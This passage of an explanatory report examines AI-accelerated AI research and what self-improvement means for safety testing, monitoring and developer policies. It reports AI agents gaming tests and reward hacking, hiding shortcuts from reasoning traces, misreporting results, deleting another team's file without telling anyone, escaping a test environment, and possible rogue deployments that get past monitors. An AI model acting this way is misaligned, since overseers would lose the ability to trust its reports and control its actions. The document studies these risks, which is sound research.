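OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of agent computation in a day. An agent that finishes fewer than half of these research tasks alone seems poorly suited to an intern's work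 on jobs lasting several days, unless a person keeps stepping in. OpenAI's definition allows for such help, and its researchers do still direct the work. But if agents need that help, the researchers' time continues to limit how much they can add.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tried to measure whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. Anthropic invited METR in, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined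 data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Still, no outside group had seen so much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, compute use by area, and a forecast for a future model.

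METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

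The interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise and considerably weaken the finding. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case most of the finding would still hold.

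METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI's contribution to the increase would be about 0.8 times the earlier pace. METR thinks other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

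Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors, which is a plausible reason. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The 80% figure is therefore mostly an expert judgement that outsiders have to take on trust, whereas they can at least partly dispute the benchmark trend.

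Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, because it was about to sell shares and would benefit from looking fast, and a reason to estimate low, because its safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling.

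### Other reasons the line could steepen

A steeper trend can have causes other than AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. The likely cause was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, since AI agents were still too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by about the same amount, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later.

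Epoch AI provides some support for part of this account. It found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability around when reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. So a new training method can double the pace of progress on some benchmarks even when AI systems didn't do the research behind it.

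This is a serious alternative, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out, because a company can get more from a new method without increasing its compute any faster. It also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. METR disagrees about what is keeping progress fast now, but Anthropic redacted that part of METR's reasoning. Future models should help tell the explanations apart. A delayed benefit from reasoning training would produce one change of slope and then a straight line, while growing automation should make the line keep bending upwards.

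The size of the newest models may also explain some of the faster progress. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year and a much larger model adds a single jump of 10, that year's gain is 1.7 times the usual one, although the underlying pace hasn't changed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's larger family of models, and found that it fitted well if the slope also rose to 1.63 times its earlier level. The chart has so few models that several lines fit. Mowshowitz thinks the results for public models alone could be explained by a jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models METR added make this explanation hard to maintain.

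The benchmarks are another weak point. Models score close to the maximum on many of those in Anthropic's index, so the results depend heavily on small differences. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with METR's tests of public models. The abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

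### Cotra's chain from two to ten

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a figure of about ten in four steps:

1. **AI has roughly doubled the growth of effective compute.** Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. This step accepts METR's estimate, credits AI with most of the acceleration, and assumes that benchmark points track effective compute.
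2. **All the extra speed comes from better methods.** AI hasn't made Anthropic's stock of chips grow faster, so improvements in efficiency must more than double their pace. If they used to supply half of the growth, they now have to come 3 times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's figures.
3. **Labour and experiments matter equally.** In the simplest model, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute for experiments. With no extra compute, finding methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
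4. **Ideas get harder to find.** After months of faster progress, researchers have used up easy discoveries sooner than they otherwise would, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour than starting it did. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

Her figure describes researchers who can think, read, type and do everything else ten times faster. That is a bigger speedup than giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

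The logic is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the initial estimate of how much AI has sped up overall progress. The table applies the second and third steps to different estimates and leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall pace due to AI, compared with before | Pace of better methods needed | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
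| 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models gives roughly the top row. Researchers would then need to be only two or three times as fast, close to what Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code. The weight on labour matters less. Using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 instead of one half lowers the 9 in the bottom row to 7.4.

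Cotra notes that Anthropic staff now informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to her estimate and gives it some support, but staff estimates have been unreliable before. If Kwa's figure of 2.5 was about right for the second quarter, a tenfold gain by October would mean that researchers had sped up another fourfold in a few months, or that AI was already helping them a great deal outside coding. Either is possible, but it seems at least as likely that the overall acceleration due to AI is somewhat below a factor of 2.

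Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's report in their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. They now all expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI will reach the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, and in half of those, AI reaches that point by February 2027. The date is later when they also require the speed-up to be only 1.2 times in May.

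When a model gave a result such a low probability, the result can mean that the world is on one of the model's fastest paths, that the model is wrong, or that the measurement is wrong. Keeping only the futures that match the measurement accounts only for the first possibility. Lifland and colleagues explored what their model got wrong but reached no firm conclusions, and their simpler extrapolations point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. METR's report was the biggest single influence on the new forecasts, so they share its main weakness.

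### Google DeepMind's steady trend

If heavy use of AI were enough to double the rate of progress, other leading developers should see a similar speedup. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had not seen one. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published that month, reports that AI writes most of the company's production code, but an internal index of model capability has risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

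Google's report shows that a developer can hand over most of its coding to AI without a visible change in how fast its models improve. Anthropic's figure of 80% of merged code is therefore weak evidence of acceleration by itself. The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic may have stronger agents or use them better, or Google's index may miss gains that Anthropic's detects. It is also possible that Anthropic's acceleration had another cause, as nostalgebraist suggests, and that neither company has gained much from automated research yet.

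Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, later sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview that The News International covered in November 2026 (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The term there meant AI helping people build its successors, not building them alone. Conditions may have changed in the weeks since the October report, but a measured trend deserves more weight than an interview remark, especially when "major factor" could describe help that merely keeps progress at its usual pace.

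### Inventing a training method

Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tests whether AI models can invent a training method as good as a recent human one, a kind of research that company statistics barely measure. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain respectively, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

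This comparison covers one problem and a small number of models, and it favors the human method, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. People also try many ideas that fail, so a typical week's effort by a human researcher might not have achieved 15% of the gain either. The comparison is still relevant because progress in AI depends on the occasional successes. Hong reported that Epoch AI's November tests of newer models on its own work found a similar weakness. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and struggle to identify the most important findings.

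These results don't necessarily conflict with METR's. An agent that can't invent a good training method can still write the code for twenty ideas that people had, run them overnight and report which ones worked. Agents could speed up progress considerably while people have good ideas waiting to be tested. After that, the shortage of ideas would limit progress, and faster agents would add little.

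### When the feedback sustains itself

A speed-up caused by AI may still depend on a growing supply of chips and staff. In July 2026, Whitfill and Cunningham's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimated that the feedback raises research productivity by about 9% per index point, below the 15% needed for acceleration to sustain itself.

METR's findings allow a crude update. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year. If those points are comparable to the ones in Whitfill and Cunningham's threshold of 15% a point, research labour would have to become about 58 times as productive in a year to meet it (1.15<sup>29</sup> ≈ 58). Cotra's tenfold gain, even if all of it came within the past year, is only about 8% a point. So METR could be right that progress has doubled and that AI is the main reason, and the feedback could still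 be too weak to keep accelerating progress without outside help.

But the yearly average may hide a rising trend. Lifland and colleagues infer that recent points have each added more to research productivity than earlier ones. If that continues, later models could pass the threshold even though the average so far is well below it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

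Computing power is also still growing, by about threefold a year, Kwa estimates. Under Greenblatt's rule, that growth alone multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 each year, before counting any improvement in the agents. A developer adding hardware at that rate can keep speeding up for some time, even if the feedback from AI work on AI research would not sustain itself.

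## What self-improvement does to safety tests and monitoring

If Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, safety testers have about half as long to study each new level of capability. Self-improvement also causes problems that more time wouldn't solve. It can change a system after the test, and it can reward a system for looking better than it is.

### Results that go stale

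Safety testers want to know whether a system can do something dangerous, and whether it would. Both answers depend not only on the model's weights but also on the scaffold, the stored notes, the thinking budget and the number of attempts. A change to any of these can make an old result wrong.

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into a practice computer network, and treats a success rate below 10% as safe. The model succeeds in 2% of attempts, so it passes. But someone who runs the same model 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>), which is well above the 10% limit. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 10%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.1% or less. Testers would need to see roughly 2,800 failures in a row to be 95% confident of that.

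Repeated attempts help with break-ins because the attacker can easily tell when one has worked. A hundred attempts at a recipe for a dangerous chemical may be little better than one, because a wrong recipe may look just like a right one.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, puts the chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4% per attempt. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 76% chance of producing at least one success. But results from one of the company's public competitions suggest that attempts aren't independent. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, more than 1,200 each on average, and 2.8% of the messages got past a model's safeguards. At that rate, anyone who sent 200 independent messages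 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants did. Some of the others probably sent very few messages, but skill must also have mattered. An ordinary user who makes 100 attempts is probably less likely to succeed than the formula implies, while an expert may need only a few attempts.

Stored notes can change a system's behaviour even more. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open coding model, work on software repair tasks for three rounds and collect general strategies as it went. They tested its responses to requests for harmful code before this process, and again with the strategies in its instructions. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights stayed the same, and a developer who tested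 the agent only before it collected the strategies would have reported a near-perfect refusal rate. This result comes from one agent, and both its notes and the harmful requests were about programming. Notes on an unrelated subject might do less damage.

One answer is to keep testing the whole system. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and how the companies used and monitored them (*Progress Report*, 2026). It considers periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising than assessments of a single model at its release. Such a review would reveal a new scaffold, though perhaps months after the company adopted it. Yang and colleagues instead propose continuous automatic evaluation, because fixed benchmarks soon go out of date and human evaluators can't keep up. That would be quicker, but it would give AI systems more influence over their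 own test results.

Testers can also build in a margin by giving a model more attempts and a better scaffold than its users are likely to have. But an agent that improves its own scaffold uses up that margin, and nobody knows in advance how fast.

### When the loop optimises the mistakes in the test

Every automatic measure of success has gaps, and a system that exploits them to score well without doing what the measure was meant to capture is reward hacking. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest is good at finding such gaps. If it produces 80 new agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, and each has a 2% chance of containing a cheat that earns full marks, there is an 80% chance that at least one agent cheats. That agent will outscore agents that don't cheat, so the loop will tend to choose it as a parent, and its descendants will inherit the cheat. The Darwin Gödel Machine did produce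 an agent that raised its score by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan measured the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same test.

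| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one failure in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If a scenario had only one variant, a single cheating run would add 0.8 points to a model's average, so the order of the models at the top means little. The difference between average cheating rates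 of 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, and it shows that frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training by reward.

Even a low rate of cheating matters in a long loop. If each run had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, 100 runs would include at least one cheat 55% of the time. The tasks in an improvement loop may also be harder than Gray Swan's, and difficulty seems to encourage cheating. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when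 asked. InternetUA reports that in the same month a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as acceptable, 33% cheated in the first round, with no earlier work to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Even on a new task with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32%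 of agents that had seen only an empty record.

The 33% rate is far above Gray Swan's rates for the best models, perhaps because the instructions made passing the tests sound like the whole job. The comparisons within the experiments are more informative than the rates, because the agents differed only in what they had seen. These comparisons matter for self-improvement because many systems keep an archive of earlier attempts for later agents to build on, and those agents may learn a cheat that was rejected but left in the archive.

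People can catch more cheating by designing tasks to reveal it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspectors and AI judges are both unreliable at spotting cheats. The benchmark places known loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can tell with certainty whether an agent used one. It also tests whether a warning in the instructions stops agents from using loopholes the warning didn't mention. However, the method can't count cheats that use any other loophole, and those are the most dangerous ones a long search can find.

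### Why reasoning traces are useful, and fragile

An overseer who can read how a system reached its answer doesn't have to rely on the score alone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning traces give people an unusually good view of what an AI system is doing, but that developers could easily lose this view. Their argument starts with the design of Transformer models, which pass information upwards through a fixed number of layers for each word they write. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the text.

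If a dangerous plan takes more reasoning than a model can do silently, part of the plan has to appear in the reasoning trace. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from a propensity to think out loud, which leads models to write down reasoning they could have done silently. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, but it is often unclear whether they had to write this down or just tended to. The difference matters because a model could lose the propensity while still needing to write out harder reasoning. Even when a model has to write, a monitor may not see the dangerous part of the plan. The trace might contain only the harmless steps, or the model might come to use words in ways that people can't follow.

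Several forms of self-improvement put pressure on the trace:

- **Reinforcement learning on results** rewards right answers however the model reaches them, so nothing keeps the reasoning readable, and with enough training it may drift away from ordinary language.
- **Penalties on length**, which developers use to teach models to manage their thinking budgets, may lead a model to leave out steps that a monitor needs.
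- **Repairs between training runs** can have the same effect as training on the trace. If developers find cheats by reading traces and then fix the tasks that allowed them, the cheats that survive from one run to the next will be those that the traces didn't reveal.
- **New architectures** may reason in internal numbers instead of words. An automated researcher that looked only for better performance would have no reason to avoid such a design for its successor.

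Penalising the trace directly is probably the worst mistake. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point and the training algorithm subtracts 0.3 whenever the trace mentions it. A model that takes the shortcut gets 0.7 if it mentions it and the full point if it doesn't. Training will then favour leaving the shortcut out of the trace, and it won't discourage taking the shortcut unless an honest method earns more.

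In a small training run, separate from its production models, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that are associated with hacking increased by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

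If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the traces would have seen the open shortcuts fall from 89 to 80 and might have thought the model was behaving better. In a comparable run without the penalty on the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The size of the effect could be quite different in a large production model.

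Some models may also be able to control what they reveal. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning trace better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Safety tests won't reveal an ability that their designers haven't thought to measure. However, a model that can control its trace doesn't necessarily use that ability to hide anything.

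For now, the traces seem informative. METR found that the most capable models at the four companies it studied relied on natural language for hard tasks, and that their architecture makes long chains of reasoning impossible without it. Real monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, though their quality varied. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI got past its monitors with modest effort, but monitors that had also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A current model can't easily plan without such notes, so METR concluded that the same task would be very hard for one.

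METR also judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the conclusion about monitoring may not hold for long either.

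*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about fragility. The researchers trained models explicitly to be easier to monitor and found improvements even in models whose traces had become less informative. This is consistent with Google's experience, because penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts encourages it to leave them out, while rewarding traces that help an observer predict its behaviour would encourage it to include them. The researchers say it isn't yet clear whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. Recent models have also become better at solving problems without written reasoning, which leaves no trace for such training to make more informative.

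For that reason, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers need to test what dangerous things a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If the model can't cause a catastrophe that way, a developer can reasonably base part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) on reading its written reasoning. Otherwise, the absence of anything alarming in that reasoning is little evidence that the model is safe.

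### What self-training wears away and passes on

Notes and scaffolds can make a system less safe without changing its weights. People can delete notes and scaffolds, but damage to the weights is harder to undo. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks they set themselves, including models from Absolute Zero. Every model became less safe on their tests. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps, safety declined gradually, without a sudden drop that a developer might have noticed.

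An agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures also became less cautious. It had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, but after this training it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

These declines in safety may come more from forgetting than from new aims. Training on code or computer tasks changes weights that the model also uses to refuse requests, and nothing in the practice material rewards it for keeping that ability. Some of the Absolute Zero models started from base models, which hadn't been taught what to refuse as chat models are, so their decline is less worrying. But another self-trained model, AgentGen, started from an ordinary chat model with 70 billion parameters and also became less safe. A developer could mix examples of safe behaviour into the training, though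 Shao and colleagues note that people have less control over the data when the system generates it.

An agent can also learn a bad goal from its own success. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received. In one, a service agent had earned good ratings by giving refunds, and began to offer them to customers who hadn't asked. In another, a medical agent whose notes favoured reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had worked before but harmed the user or the business. The researchers designed most of the histories by hand to make these actions tempting, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. They saw similar results when they simulated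 whole conversations instead.

A model can even pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the preference, then trained a student model, a copy of the original, on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. Numbers from a badly behaved teacher also produced a badly behaved student. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student did not start from the same, or nearly the same, model.

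In self-training, teacher and student always start from the same model, which is the worst case for this kind of inheritance. Even if a developer filters out every visibly bad example, the remaining examples may still pass on the teacher's flaws. A successor trained from scratch should be less likely to inherit those flaws, unless its developer trains it on the old model's reasoning and the two models had similar starting points.

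Developers could try to correct the successor with alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as they intend. But in December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that passes safety tests in familiar situations might therefore behave differently on an unfamiliar job, such as choosing its successor's training data. This is a reason to test models on that job directly, though it doesn't show that they will do it badly.

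### Using AI to make AI safer

Self-improvement can also help with safety, because some failures result from poor reasoning rather than bad intentions. The agent in Gray Swan's test would have followed the rule it broke if it had checked who was using the large file before deleting it. A model that reasons well can work out how a general rule applies to a case the rule's writers didn't foresee. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, both have low cheating rates, which is consistent with this view. But their developers may also have trained them harder against cheating. Better reasoning also helps only if a model is trying to follow the rule.

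AI could also speed up alignment research itself. In the Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap and two researchers recovered 23%, the problem was one that self-improvement makes urgent: how can people supervise a model more capable than they are? A weak model played the part of the people and labelled examples on which a stronger model trained. If w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct labels, and s is its accuracy when it trains with only the weak model's help, then

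share of the gap recovered = (s − w)/(c − w)

If w is 60% and c is 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6%. Recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%, so the model would have learned almost as much from a poor teacher as from a perfect one.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings. They made much less progress when they all started from the same place, because they soon settled on similar ideas. Vague suggestions of different starting points helped, while a fixed workflow slowed them down. The best method, which the agents had developed on chat data, also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding worse.

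In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. It added only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's judgements well enough. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

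The agents also cheated by raising their scores without solving the supervision problem. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these methods, and when the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, so the cheating doesn't invalidate the 97%. But the transfer to new subjects is better evidence than that figure, because the agents could submit as many answers as they liked and see the scores.

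A later Anthropic experiment came closer to real alignment training. Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and privacy violations, by reading the literature, proposing training methods and testing them. Anthropic reports improvements in all ten, which held up on tests that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while methods from experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing the results, so this comparison is weak evidence of who is better at the work.

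In the most relevant test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it found a method that used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The result was considerably better than that of the failed trial on Sonnet 4, and it shows that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on benchmarks that people had already built, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

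The experiment depended on monitoring too. Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because these attempts still tend to show up in the model's written reasoning. If future models' written reasoning reveals less of their cheating, automated alignment research will become harder to trust just as developers come to rely on it more. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model in a self-improvement loop would normally go through next.

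## What developers have promised to do, and when

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for handling models that could cause catastrophic harm, and all three cover AI that speeds up AI research. Each policy sets a threshold, describes how the company will judge whether its models have reached it, and lists what the company will do if they have. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily and can rewrite them, though lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

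### Three thresholds

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, models can reach the threshold for automated research in two ways. They might be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there might be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

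- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and also twice as fast as in the fastest earlier stretch of at least three model generations.
- Automated research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

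Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' progress in one. In its example, training compute and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If training compute still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, as much as it normally does in three years. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough to double the pace.

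OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. It has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is at the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is at the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The speed test for Critical is therefore a fivefold acceleration, far above the doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic's threshold requires.

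The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. Google reaches the first when its use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. In October, the company said its models were still improving at a steady rate, which would put it below the first level.

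The consequences differ too. OpenAI won't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. It promises to halt further development if it hasn't worked out what those safeguards should be. The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines which safeguards would be good enough for the Critical level or what would make a research scientist "superhuman". Google calls for a safety case and stronger protection of the model's weights. Anthropic promises mainly to analyse and report, as described below.

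### What sets off a new assessment

Safety test results can become misleading when a developer changes the system around a model, so it matters which changes require the developer to reassess the system.

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | A separate analysis if a public model is significantly more capable than those already analysed; otherwise the next scheduled report | Every frontier model planned for release; smaller updates if capability rises unexpectedly | The first release of a frontier model; later versions if they perform materially better |
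| New scaffold, same weights | No trigger of its own | An agent that substantially raises the frontier of capability, or a significant change in how people can use the model | No trigger of its own |
| Longer thinking | No trigger of its own | No trigger of its own, but tests use the most capable settings | No trigger of its own |
| Internal deployment | An analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly greater risks | Significant internal agents, if they substantially raise the frontier | A safety case for large-scale internal use once a model reaches a research threshold |

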